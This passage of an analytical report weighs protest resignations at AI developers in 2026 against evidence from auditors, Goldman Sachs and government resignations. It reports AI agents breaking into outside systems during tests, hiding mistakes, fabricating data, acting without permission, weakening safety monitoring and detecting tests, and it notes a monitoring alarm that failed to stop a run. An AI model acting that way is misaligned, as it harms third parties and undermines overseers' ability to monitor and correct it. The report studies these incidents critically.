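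Paul Griffin and David Lont found in 2010 that share prices fell most after auditor resignations at companies with a history of securities lawsuits or a high risk of bankruptcy. *Audit fees around dismissals and resignations* (Griffin and Lont, 2011) showed that both the departing and new auditors usually charged these clients unusually high fees. This suggests that the new auditor, which had no quarrel with the client, also thought the work was risky. Outsiders have no equally convenient measure for safety staff, although a developer struggling for months to fill a senior safety job would be a similar hint.

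*Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows* (Roddel, 2021) describes research by Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens on about 1,400 dismissals. Companies have to disclose disagreements with an auditor they dismiss. These disclosures did not help to predict which companies would later correct their accounts, but the timing of the dismissal did. Companies usually settle on an auditor early in the financial year, and a later correction was roughly 40 percent more likely after a dismissal in the second half of the year or during the year-end audit. The risk after these late dismissals came close to the risk after resignations, which are much rarer, according to *CFO*.

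Companies that dismissed their auditors late were no more likely to admit to a dispute. Asking companies directly sometimes worked better. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission asked Blue Wave Group why it had fired its auditor, and the company gave a detailed list of complaints, including that its main contact at the audit firm was still a student.

This weakness in official explanations applies more to OpenAI's statements about the safety researchers it dismissed in 2026 than to resignation essays. In the auditor cases, companies wrote the explanations and had reason to keep them bland, whereas a safety researcher who resigns in protest writes their own. Agrawal noticed the same difference in boardroom disputes, where companies tended to disclose the minimum and departing directors "often don't hold back". If a law required AI developers to report safety departures, the names and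 dates might be more useful than the reasons the developers gave.

### Ordinary employees

Most people who leave AI developers are employees rather than directors or auditors, who have formal duties to oversee a company. Companies rarely publish how many employees quit, so researchers have looked for turnover data elsewhere.

In a 2022 study in *Management Science*, Qin Li, Ben Lourie, Alexander Nekrasov and Terry Shevlin used employees' online career profiles to measure turnover at American listed companies. Companies with higher turnover went on to have lower profitability, slower sales growth and less predictable results. The profiles don't show why someone left, so the researchers could not cleanly separate people who quit from people who lost their jobs. Staff might have left because they expected a bad year, or their departures might have caused one by depriving the company of their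 experience.

The study measured financial results, not safety, and the two can move in opposite directions. An AI developer that lost its most cautious employees might launch products faster and earn more for a while. The method is more promising than the result, because anyone could use similar profiles to estimate how quickly safety staff leave each AI developer compared with its other engineers. Companies don't disclose these rates, so the estimates would be a start, although they would miss safety researchers who have no public profile.

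Dennis Campbell and Ruidi Shang, also writing in *Management Science* in 2022, studied what employees say rather than whether they leave. They estimated each company's risk of misconduct from the text of reviews that current and former employees posted on the website Glassdoor. Their measure improved predictions of later violations even after they accounted for the company's size, industry, past violations and press coverage. It also predicted whistleblower complaints.

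This evidence is some of the best support for the idea that ordinary employees know things about a company's culture that outsiders don't. It comes from reviews by many people, most of whom weren't trying to expose anything, so it depends much less on one person's judgement than a resignation essay does. But the study counted only violations that regulators had found and penalised, and few safety rules apply to AI developers. A safety team of 30 people might also produce only a handful of reviews, some of them unrelated to safety.

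### Greg Smith and Goldman Sachs

Large samples can show that departures tend to precede trouble, but not whether a particular leaver is right. Greg Smith resigned from the investment bank Goldman Sachs on 14 March 2012 with an opinion piece in *The New York Times* headlined "Why I Am Leaving Goldman Sachs". He had worked there for almost 12 years and sold derivatives to clients from its London office. He called the bank's culture "toxic and destructive" and wrote that his colleagues cared more about making money from clients than about helping them.

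Most of this was Smith's judgement of Goldman's culture, and he wrote that he knew of no illegal behaviour. His most memorable claim was that over the previous year he had seen five managing directors refer to clients as "muppets", sometimes in internal emails. He named neither the managers nor the clients, so only Goldman could check the claim.

Goldman's shares fell by more than 3 percent that day, reducing the bank's market value by about $2 billion. Its leaders replied that the essay did not reflect the firm's values or how most of its staff saw the firm, and pointed out that Smith was one of nearly 12,000 vice presidents. The bank reportedly searched its emails for "muppet" and found that nearly all the results concerned a recent film. Later that year, shortly before Smith published a book, the bank also told journalists that he had asked for a large pay rise and a promotion and had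 received neither.

Smith may have been a disappointed employee, but the bank would have had the same reason to publicise his pay dispute even if everything he wrote was true. An email search also could not show what people said aloud. Outsiders were left with one insider's description of the culture and the company's denial, much as they were when Robinson left OpenAI.

Later events did not settle the matter either. In 2020 Goldman agreed to pay more than $2.9 billion over its part in the 1MDB scandal, in which officials and their associates looted a Malaysian state fund for which the bank had sold bonds. The first of those bond sales took place about two months after Smith resigned. The scandal does not prove that he was right about the bank's attitude to clients, because he worked in a different business and had not mentioned anything like it. A large investment bank also has a good chance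 of some scandal over eight years, whether or not anyone resigns in protest.

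## Have the warnings been borne out?

Outsiders can now check some of the claims that people made when they left AI developers against what companies, journalists and outside testers have published since 2024. The table rates ten of these claims. A claim is supported if later evidence from someone else agrees with it, untested if settling it depends on information that isn't public or events that haven't happened yet, and untestable if it is too vague to check.

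| Who and when | Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | His team struggled to get computing power | Supported | Several other insiders confirmed it |
| Kokotajlo, August 2024 | OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to 16 | Partly supported | Most of those who left can be named |
| Adler, January 2025 | No developer had solved alignment | Supported | OpenAI wrote much the same in September 2026 |
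| Sharma, February 2026 | People at Anthropic find it hard to act on their values | Untestable | He named no decision |
| Hitzig, February 2026 | Advertising will push OpenAI to override its own rules | Untested | She expected this to happen later |
| Kalinowski, March 2026 | OpenAI rushed its Pentagon deal | Supported | Altman conceded it |
| Turner, July 2026 | Google managers promised to resist the Pentagon | Untested | It rests on his own account |
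| Coxon, September 2026 | AI models are becoming harder to monitor | Supported | British government testers reported the same in December |
| Robinson, October 2026 | Trial and error guarantees periodic failures | Supported in part | Failures keep occurring, but their cause is disputed |
| Robinson, October 2026 | The failures are growing in scale | Untested | No consistent record exists |

No claim in the table is rated "contradicted", but this is weaker evidence for the warnings than it seems. The developers hold most of the records that could prove a former employee wrong, and they may have reasons not to publish them even when doing so would disprove a claim.

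### Leike and the 20 percent pledge

Jan Leike's complaint about computing power is the best supported. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling superintelligence. Leike resigned ten months later. Within days, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with his team who said it had never received anything close to that share.

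The sources also said that OpenAI set each team's computing budget every quarter and let researchers ask for extra capacity in between, but that senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. One said it had existed from the start.

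In April 2026, four people who had worked on or closely with the team were cited in a *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz as saying that it got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's computing power, according to a long extract in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputed. Some of the four may also have spoken to Kahn two years earlier, so the two articles may have fewer than ten separate sources between them. Altman's public reply to Leike in 2024 isn't further confirmation, because he agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do but did not mention computing power.

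It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its pledge. The 20 percent referred to the computing power it had secured by July 2023, and the company never told the team how it would spread this over four years. An even spread would be 5 percent a year. If, hypothetically, OpenAI's total capacity had doubled by early 2024, 2 percent of the new total would equal 4 percent of the old one, only slightly below that 5 percent. One of Kahn's sources pointed out that the company could provide 1 or 2 percent for three years and nearly all the rest in the fourth. On that reading, nobody can say that OpenAI has broken its promise until July 2027.

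This was probably not the plan. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI also closed the team less than a year into the four-year period.

In a letter to US senators in the summer of 2024, OpenAI also argued that the 20 percent had always been for safety work across the company and that it was still honouring the commitment. The original announcement partly supports this, since it said that many teams would contribute. But it promised the computing power specifically for work on superintelligence, and described work on the safety of existing models as additional. Counting safety work across the company towards the 20 percent made the commitment easier to meet.

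Leike's claim that his team sometimes struggled for computing power doesn't depend on any of this. The insiders who spoke to Kahn and *The New Yorker* agreed with him.

### Staff numbers and unsolved problems

Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI had lost nearly half its AGI safety staff is rougher, but outsiders can partly reconstruct it. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names eight people who had left, in addition to Leike and Sutskever. If all ten belonged to the group Kokotajlo meant, they account for most of the 14 or so departures his estimate implies. The day after the article appeared, OpenAI sent Goldman a statement saying it was proud of its safety record, but it did not offer a different figure.

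Rosie Campbell, who had complained that OpenAI's culture had changed, gave more specifics when she testified in court in May 2026. She said that OpenAI had told her it would dissolve her team, and that she saw no other job there in which she could do the work she wanted (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). This is still her own account, so it does more to explain her judgement than to confirm it.

Steven Adler claimed that no developer had solved alignment, which was already well known in January 2025. The companies have since become much franker about it. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Adler had also called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. OpenAI's statement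 makes that description seem more reasonable, although it can't show how the race will turn out.

### Robinson and the rogue agents

Bot Mutiny quotes David Robinson's argument about OpenAI that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that "the scale of those failures is growing".

By the time he wrote this, on 3 October 2026, OpenAI had already made several disclosures. In July it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which described how a model built for long tasks had failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI noticed the failures while a limited number of staff were using the model, and paused access. The same month it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In August it announced that it had stopped training its latest models for two weeks. On 16 September it disclosed six more incidents, in which models had tried to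 hide mistakes, made up data or acted without permission.

Robinson was therefore explaining failures that everybody knew about rather than predicting them, and an explanation needs a different test from a forecast.

Robinson's essay describes an incident that bears directly on how well OpenAI learned from its mistakes. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company introduced monitoring meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of any worrying activity. If staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the run immediately, according to Fortune (2026). In a later training run, the alarm went off but the system did not shut the model down. Staff stopped it by hand two and a half hours later, according to a Chinese account of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. If the new rule already applied and nobody had ruled out a real problem, they took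 five times as long as it allowed.

That supports his view that fixing problems after they appear leaves gaps. But the September incidents all happened during training or testing, and testing is supposed to find problems before release. OpenAI could say the same of the model it paused in July. This defence is weaker in the Hugging Face case, because breaking into another company's computers during a test already causes some of the harm the test was meant to prevent.

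After his essay, OpenAI disclosed another four incidents on 16 October, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of them critical, although it had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. That brought the total to 19, most of them from May or June. On 20 October, ABC News reported two recent cases in which OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

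The October disclosures don't prove that Robinson was right about growing failures. Most of the 19 incidents took place months before he resigned. OpenAI had also promised in September to publish such cases more systematically, so more disclosures were almost certain in October whether its safety was getting better or worse. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues at the same time. A company that makes it easier for staff to report problems will usually hear about more of them. The number of recorded boardroom disputes in the United States similarly jumped after 2004, when companies had to start disclosing them.

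Showing that failures are becoming more severe would require several years of consistent severity ratings, and no such record goes back before September 2026. The incidents of 2026 look more serious than anything OpenAI had disclosed before, which makes Robinson's claim plausible, but more capable models could produce that pattern even at a very careful company. His proposed alternative, a developer run like a nuclear plant, doesn't exist yet, so nobody can compare it with OpenAI.

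### Hitzig's warning about advertising

Zoë Hitzig predicted that advertising would push OpenAI to override its own rules, and it is still unclear whether she was right. Those rules include labelling advertisements, as Tech Brew notes, and keeping them from influencing ChatGPT's answers.

She expected OpenAI to keep its promises at first, so ten months of good behaviour would not be evidence against her warning. The clearest confirmation would be a change in the rules, such as letting advertisers use more of what people tell the chatbot, while growth in the advertising business alone would not support her case. According to 10News' *AI safety shake-up*, she also feared that OpenAI would repeat what she saw as social media's central mistake and design its product to hold people's attention. OpenAI could do this without breaking any published promise, and outsiders would struggle to detect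 it unless the company revealed how it measures success when it trains its models.

Altman's change of mind about advertising is weak evidence for Hitzig's view, because it shows that the company's position can change when it needs revenue. But dropping a personal dislike of advertisements is very different from breaking a promise to users. Hitzig didn't say when she expected the rules to weaken, so her warning could remain untested for years.

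### Sharma's letter and Anthropic's pause pledge

Mrinank Sharma announced on 9 February 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. On 24 February, Anthropic published a new version of its responsible scaling policy that dropped its best-known promise, to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks. The company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

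The policy change does little to confirm Sharma's warning, because he never mentioned the policy and his warning would fit almost any bad news. He led a safety team and may well have known that a change was coming, and his letter had a sentence about how hard it is to let values govern actions. But readers could have connected that sentence to a military contract, a rushed launch or a pay dispute if one of those had come to light that month instead.

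Anthropic's reasoning is easier to assess than Sharma's. A pause by one developer does little good if the others carry on, and it might do harm if that developer is the most careful. But this argument applies whenever a company has a less scrupulous competitor, which is nearly always, so it could justify dropping almost any costly precaution. Jacob Coxon attributed the same reasoning to people at Anthropic when he resigned seven months later, and the company's explanation for the February change supports his description.

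Removing the promise doesn't show that Anthropic has done anything dangerous. The change would matter most if the company built a model whose risks it could not control and kept going when the old policy would have required it to stop. Outsiders might not find out, because Anthropic would largely be judging its own models.

In August, when OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, Anthropic said that its own commitment to safe scaling had not changed and that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). These statements fit badly with four incidents that Anthropic reported between 30 July and 9 September, in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but the tests had mistakenly been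 left connected to the internet. The company's review found that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real, and called their behaviour misaligned.

Coxon had told a reporter that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. The break-ins don't contradict him, because a badly configured test may be an honest mistake, but they do suggest that his statement covered less than it seemed to. In the same interview, published in Axios as *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he described models that can detect when they are being tested as "a daily fact" of the work. In Anthropic's incidents the reverse happened, and the models mistakenly treated a real network as part of a test. In either case, a developer can't assume that a model will behave in real use as it does in a test.

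According to Axios, Coxon quit partly because AI models were becoming harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reached a similar conclusion in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. This is one of the few cases where an independent organisation has published supporting evidence after a resignation.

### Did resignations tell the companies apart?

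CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three. Since all four developers' models have been involved in break-ins, outsiders can ask whether the staff who resigned before that summer had warned about the right companies.

| Company | Widely reported public departures, January 2024 to June 2026 | Disclosed or confirmed by late October 2026 |
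|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | Hugging Face break-in, and many cases of other misbehaviour |
| Anthropic | 1 (Sharma) | Four incidents involving break-ins |
| Google | 0 | Break-ins at three companies |
| Meta | 0 | Break-in at one company |

The companies' published incident counts aren't comparable, so they aren't a fair test of the warnings. OpenAI had by far the most critics and has also published by far the most incidents, which appears to support the warnings. But its list includes models that made up data or hid mistakes, and the other companies may have seen plenty of that without publishing it. The list comes from what *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes as a new disclosure framework, and ranking the companies by these counts would penalize OpenAI for adopting it. A fair comparison would need outside auditors to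 run similar tests at each company and count the incidents in the same way.

All four companies had models that broke into somebody else's systems, so by that yes-or-no measure, the number of earlier resignations could not have separated the safe companies from the unsafe ones. An outsider who took the lack of public critics at Google and Meta as a sign that they would avoid this kind of accident would have been wrong about both. This is only one kind of accident in one year, so it doesn't show that silence is never informative. Meta might still be better or worse than OpenAI at preventing other kinds of harm.

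None of the eight people who left before July had warned that agents would escape from badly isolated tests. They had complained about research budgets, advertising, a Pentagon contract and the industry's general lack of readiness. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in mid-July, but he too was objecting to military work. Counting the break-ins as confirmation of their warnings would be judging them with hindsight.

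Leike's case shows how hindsight can mislead. His team was supposed to work out how to stop a very capable AI from going rogue. OpenAI gave the team far less computing power than it had promised, and two years later OpenAI's agents went rogue. But Leike moved to Anthropic to continue that kind of research, and Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems. OpenAI might have had fewer or milder incidents if it had kept its promise, but the evidence from the two companies can't establish that.

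The break-ins fit the claims about the whole industry better than those about any one employer. Miles Brundage wrote in 2024 that no leading developer was ready for AGI, and Adler argued a few months later that competition would push even responsible developers to hurry. Their claims could explain why four competing companies had similar accidents within a few months. Another possible explanation is that all four had begun giving much more capable agents the same kinds of hacking tests, without enough experience of containing such agents.

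## What followed protest resignations in government?

The effects of protest resignations are easier to study in government than at AI developers, because ministers and officials have been resigning publicly for more than a century and the record usually shows what their governments did next. But researchers have mostly used that record to count the protesters and follow their careers, and have rarely measured whether policy changed.

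### How often officials protest

The political scientist Edward Weisband and the lawyer Thomas Franck made the best-known count of protest resignations in their 1975 book *Resignation in Protest*. They looked at Americans who had served as assistant secretary of a federal department or higher, or in a senior White House post, between 1900 and 1970. After excluding people who had probably left because of illness or old age, they counted 389 who had resigned by choice. Martin Herz's review of the book in the Foreign Service Journal (1975) gives their figures for the United States and Britain.

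| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigned by choice | 389 | 78 |
| Protested in public | 34 (9%) | 42 (54%) |
| Protesters who later returned to an equal or higher post | 1 of 34 (3%) | 19 of 42 (45%) |
| Quiet leavers who later returned to an equal or higher post | 73 of 355 (21%) | 15 of 36 (42%) |

Shapiro explains in *Book Review* (1976) that someone counted as a protester only if they criticised the government clearly and under their own name between six months before resigning and two years after.

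In Britain, officials who resigned in protest were about as likely to return to high office as those who left quietly. In the United States, only one of the 34 who resigned in protest returned, when about seven would have if they had returned at the same rate as those who left quietly. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Weisband and Franck attributed the difference to Parliament. A British minister who resigns usually keeps a seat there, which provides a platform and the prospect of another job when the party changes its position or its leader. An American cabinet secretary has no seat in Congress, and often comes from a company or law firm where people learn to be loyal to the team or the client. Weisband and Franck proposed amending the US constitution to require presidents to choose their cabinets from members of Congress.

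Shapiro was unconvinced by the statistics. An American who never returned to government might have been kept out for protesting, but the other party might also have won the next election, or the person might have had enough of politics. He also thought Britain needed protesters more, because Congress can investigate a president whether or not anyone resigns, while the opposition in Parliament has few other ways to learn what is going on inside the government. Officials who left quietly also returned twice as often in Britain as in the United States, so part of the difference has nothing to do with protest.

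Safety staff at AI developers are more like the American officials, since they have no legislative seat to return to. But unlike a former secretary of state, they can move to a competitor, as Jan Leike did.

None of these figures show whether the protests worked. Weisband and Franck thought a protest resignation was good for public debate even if the policy stayed the same. Shapiro replied that nobody can judge a resignation without looking at its results.

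### Resignations and opinion polls

British researchers have studied ministers in much more detail. Dowding and Kang (1998) collected cases of ministers who resigned and ministers who came under pressure but survived in *Ministerial Resignations 1945–97*, and compared the reasons across parties, prime ministers and periods. Dray extended their work to 2019 in *Sexting, War and Expenses* and found that resignations had continued to become more frequent and that policy was still an important reason for Labour ministers to resign.

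Dewan and Dowding (2005), in *The corrective effect of ministerial resignations on government popularity*, asked how a resignation affects a government's popularity with voters. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because the scandals that most reduce a government's support are also the most likely to force a minister out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government loses 4 points in the polls over a serious scandal and regains 1 when the minister resigns. Over a minor scandal it loses 1 point, and the minister stays. The government ends up 3 points down with a resignation and 1 point down without one, so the resignation looks harmful even though it recovered a point.

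To separate the effect of a resignation from the damage done by the issue behind it, Dewan and Dowding used the minister's age as an instrument. They assumed that age affects whether a minister resigns but doesn't otherwise affect the polls. If so, any link between a minister's age and the government's popularity must come from resignations. They found that a resignation had a corrective effect, raising the government's popularity once they had allowed for that damage. The method would fail if older and younger ministers tended to get into different kinds of trouble, because voters may mind some kinds more than others.

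The result has little bearing on protest resignations. In *The Impact of Individual and Collective Performance on Ministerial Tenure*, Berlinski, Dewan and Dowding (2009) later described it as showing why a prime minister gains from firing a minister caught up in a scandal. They observed that few British ministers leave office voluntarily. Between 1945 and 1997, 158 ministers faced at least one public call to resign, and the risk of losing office rose steeply after the first call. A minister who resigns over policy, however, tells voters that the government is divided and perhaps wrong, which could well make it less popular.

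A recovery in the polls also doesn't show that policy changed, since a prime minister can become more popular simply by losing an embarrassing colleague. Finding out whether a protest changed a decision requires following individual cases from the objection to the outcome.

### The Justice Department in October 1973

The most famous American case began when Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, demanded recordings President Nixon had made in the White House. Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Cox. Richardson, who had promised a Senate committee not to do so without good cause, resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2021) counts his departure as a resignation, while The Intercept (2017) says Nixon dismissed him. Robert Bork, the next in line, then fired Cox.

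The two men therefore failed to protect Cox, but the investigation continued, as they had wanted. Nixon soon gave up some of the tapes and accepted a new special prosecutor, and the House began an impeachment inquiry. Nixon resigned the following August.

Cox's dismissal would have caused an outcry even if Richardson had carried it out himself. The courts had already ordered Nixon to hand over recordings, and a Senate committee had spent the summer questioning his aides on television. The resignations probably added proof that the president's own appointees found the order indefensible, which made it harder to dismiss the outcry as partisan.

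Shapiro gives some of the credit to Bork, who stayed, kept the prosecution team running and appointed Cox's successor, Leon Jaworski, on workable terms. Bork said he had feared that further resignations would cripple the department. Richardson's disagreement with Nixon was also narrower than it looked from outside. According to Shapiro, few people knew that Richardson had encouraged Bork to carry out the order, or that Richardson had spent the previous week helping the White House look for a compromise that would have limited Cox's access to evidence.

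### The State Department and Bosnia

Four American diplomats resigned over the war in Bosnia, where Bosnian Serb forces were killing and expelling Muslims. George Kenney left in August 1992, under President George H. W. Bush. Marshall Harris, Jon Western and Stephen Walker followed in August 1993, under President Clinton. All were fairly junior, but the Los Angeles Times (1993) called their departures a dramatic break with normal practice in Washington.

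The officials who resigned wanted the United States to do more to stop the Serbs. The Christian Science Monitor's *Disagreement Over Bosnia* explains that critics of the policy favoured military action and a looser arms embargo on the Bosnian Muslims, both of which the Clinton administration had at first proposed. In August 1993 the immediate issue was a plan to partition Bosnia along ethnic lines. According to Peter Pringle in *The Independent*, Harris accused the administration of pressing the Bosnian government to accept the plan, and wrote that the administration's new threat of air strikes was too little, too late.

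The three had tried to change the policy from inside. In April, 12 officers sent Secretary of State Warren Christopher a joint message through the department's dissent channel. He met them but kept the policy. Stephen Walker later told an interviewer, the diplomat Steve Walker (no relation), that senior officials had then shut his office out of policymaking because they suspected it of leaking. Stephen Walker resigned after learning that the United States would privately push the Bosnian Muslims to sign the partition plan.

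The plan collapsed that autumn because the Bosnian parliament would not accept its terms, and there is no sign that the resignations contributed. NATO did not begin a sustained bombing campaign against the Bosnian Serbs until August 1995, two years after Harris left. The peace agreement that followed kept Bosnia as one country but gave the Serbs control of nearly half of it, which was closer to partition than the four had wanted.

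An analysis printed in the Congressional Record (1994) listed the resignations among the internal pressures on American policy, and also listed journalists, human rights groups, members of Congress and friendly governments. Much larger events came later, including the massacre of about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995 and votes in both houses of Congress to lift the arms embargo. The four who resigned may have helped persuade Congress, but the change in policy can be explained without their resignations.

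Herz argued in 1975 that a senior official's departure could start a public debate, while a junior career official who resigned publicly gained only personal satisfaction or peace of mind. That was slightly too harsh, since the four junior officials who resigned over Bosnia did start a debate, though they didn't get the decision they wanted.

### Iraq in 2003 and Gaza in 2023–24

Robin Cook was more senior than the Bosnia diplomats. He had been foreign secretary and was leader of the House of Commons when he resigned from the British cabinet on 17 March 2003, saying he could not back a war in Iraq without international agreement or support at home. The next day the Commons approved the war by 412 votes to 149, and the invasion began two days later.

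Cook was also trying to influence a clear decision that Parliament had the power to stop. But the main opposition party supported the war, so even a large rebellion in his own party could not defeat the government. Tens of thousands of British troops were already in the Gulf, which made a late change of mind very difficult. Cook told Parliament that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction in the usual sense of the term. Inspectors later found no stockpiles, so he was right about the main fact in dispute, but he had no effect on the decision.

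The American resignations over Gaza involved more people over a longer period. Josh Paul, who worked in the State Department bureau that handles arms transfers, resigned in October 2023 over the supply of weapons to Israel. By the following July, about a dozen officials from several parts of the government had left over the war. Most wanted the United States to stop sending arms or to attach real conditions to them. One of them, Stacy Gilbert, objected to a specific report to Congress, which found that Israel was not blocking humanitarian aid.

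President Biden held back one shipment of heavy bombs in May 2024 because he opposed an assault on the crowded city of Rafah. The officials who resigned had asked for much more, and most other weapons shipments continued. Members of his party, student protesters and voters in the Democratic primaries had also been pressing him to do more, so the pause is weak evidence that the resignations worked. The officials left one at a time over nine months, most were easy to replace, and their departures never made it hard for the government to carry out its policy.

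### Federal prosecutors in 2025

In February 2025 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors in Manhattan to drop a corruption case against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York. Danielle Sassoon, the acting head of the office, refused and resigned. Several other prosecutors in New York and Washington resigned within days.

Sassoon had set out her objections in a letter to the attorney general that soon became public. She wrote that at one meeting, Adams's lawyers had in effect offered his help with the administration's priorities if the department dropped the case. His lawyers and the department denied any such bargain.

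The department found other lawyers to sign the request to dismiss the criminal case. A judge has to approve a dismissal but can't force the government to prosecute, and in April Judge Dale Ho dismissed the case. He refused to let the department keep the option of bringing the charges again, because that would have left the mayor dependent on the administration's goodwill.

The prosecutors therefore lost on the main issue, but the court removed one of the dangers they had pointed out. The letter gave Ho a detailed account from someone who had been in the room. But Adams's lawyers had also asked for a permanent dismissal, and a careful judge might have noticed that danger from the department's request alone.

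### Mass resignations

Boris Johnson's fall as British prime minister in July 2022 is the clearest case of resignations forcing an outcome. In *Boris Johnson*, the social policy researcher Robert Walker studied the resignation letters. Over three days, 61 members of the government resigned and Johnson sacked another. He tried to fill the vacancies, but they grew too quickly, and on the third day he resigned as party leader.

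Many of the 61 people who resigned were not powerful. About 41 percent were junior ministers, and another 41 percent were unpaid parliamentary aides. The Institute for Government counts only 30 resignations over the same days, but also concludes that they made Johnson's position untenable. The resignations mattered because a government needs people to fill those posts, and because Johnson's party had no other quick way to remove him. He had survived a confidence vote a month earlier by 211 to 148, and its rules barred another for a year.

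Johnson was already in serious trouble. The police had fined him for attending a party during the pandemic, his party had just lost two by-elections, and a former senior civil servant had contradicted his account of what he knew about allegations against a colleague. These problems caused the resignations, and might have brought him down more slowly even if no one had resigned.

Johnson blamed the resignations on a herd instinct, and Walker thinks this explanation is closer to the truth than that of a coordinated plot. Resignations that follow other people's are weaker evidence that a complaint is correct than independent ones, but they leave a leader with just as many empty posts.

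The ministers also needed to agree only that Johnson should go, whatever their individual complaints. Walker found about 25 different reasons in the letters, and 42 percent of the letters avoided criticising Johnson directly. Agreeing on a replacement policy would have been much harder.

Group resignations achieve less when the organisation doesn't need the people who leave. Clark identified more than a hundred officials who resigned on principle during Donald Trump's first term, though 87 of them held part-time positions, mostly on advisory boards and committees. Six of the 20 members of a council on HIV/AIDS resigned together in June 2017, and Trump dismissed the rest six months later. In the two clearest successes Clark describes, senior Justice Department officials only threatened to resign.

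She also describes a protester who got what he wanted, but for another reason. In November 2020 the Justice Department's chief voter-fraud prosecutor gave up that post after the attorney general allowed prosecutors to take open investigative steps before election results were final. The department restored the old restriction in early 2021, after Joe Biden became president. The change of government explains the reversal much better than the protest does.

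### Conditions for an effect

Five conditions recur in these cases: the people leaving are senior, several leave together, a specific decision is still open, documents support the complaint, and someone outside the leadership has the power to act on it.

| Case | Senior? | Together? | Decision still open? | Documents? | Outside body with power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watergate, 1973 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the tapes | Congress and the courts, which acted | Cox lost his job, but the investigation continued |
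| Bosnia, 1992–93 | No | Three in one month | Yes | Little made public | Congress, which was divided | No change for two years |
| Iraq (Cook), 2003 | Yes | A few | Yes, for one day | No | Parliament, which backed the war | None |
| Gaza, 2023–24 | Mostly not | No | Yes, on each arms shipment | Few | Congress, which mostly supported the arms | One partial pause |
| Adams case, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, Sassoon's letter | A judge with limited power | Case dropped, but for good |
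| Johnson, 2022 | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes, a former official's letter | His party's members of Parliament | He resigned |

Six well-known cases can't show which conditions matter most. People remember the resignations that preceded something dramatic and forget many that achieved nothing or helped without attracting notice. The conditions also tend to occur together, since senior officials are more likely both to hear of a decision before it is final and to have seen the documents. The cases are still enough to rule out some simple theories.

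High rank helps, partly because senior people attract journalists' attention and partly because they take part in the decision itself, but it isn't enough on its own, as Cook found. In the Library of Congress' *Interview with Marshall Freeman Harris*, the interviewer remarks that a desk officer usually has great influence over policy but that Harris did not seem to have had it on Bosnia. A safety researcher whose managers have stopped asking for advice may also lack the influence the job usually carries.

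A protest resignation can have an effect even when only one person leaves. Geoffrey Howe resigned alone as Margaret Thatcher's deputy in November 1990, and Walker credits him with triggering the end of her government. Her party was already unhappy about a new local tax and about Europe, and its rules allowed a challenge to her leadership that month, so a single senior resignation could start a contest that many of her colleagues already wanted.

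When someone resigns over a decision that is still open, it is clear what would count as success, and other people can still act. Sassoon, for example, wanted one prosecution to continue. An organisation can accept a vaguer demand, such as "take the risks more seriously", without changing anything. But a resignation can also come too close to the deadline. Cook left so late that reversing the decision would have meant calling off an invasion.

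Documents that come out in time help outsiders decide whom to believe. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a senior legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, resigned in March 2003 because she believed that invading Iraq without new United Nations approval would be illegal. Her letter showed that the attorney general had changed his mind about the invasion's legality. It became public in 2005, too late to affect the vote on the war, though it could still embarrass the government. Stephen Walker refused to leak classified papers about Bosnia because he took his oath seriously. Safety staff bound by confidentiality agreements face a similar choice about whether to leak documents.

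An outside body with power over the leader looks like the most important condition. In the two cases where the protesters got most of what they wanted, Congress and the courts in one and a parliamentary party in the other were able and willing to pressure or remove the leader. This condition is also the hardest to separate from other explanations, because a body that is ready to act might have acted without the resignations. Few safety rules apply to AI developers, so somebody who resigns from one often has no outside authority like Judge Ho to read the letter. The people best placed to act on it may be the company's directors, investors, or hard-to-replace employees.

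## What did AI developers change afterwards?

AI developers reorganise so often that some change follows nearly every resignation, whether or not the resignation caused it.

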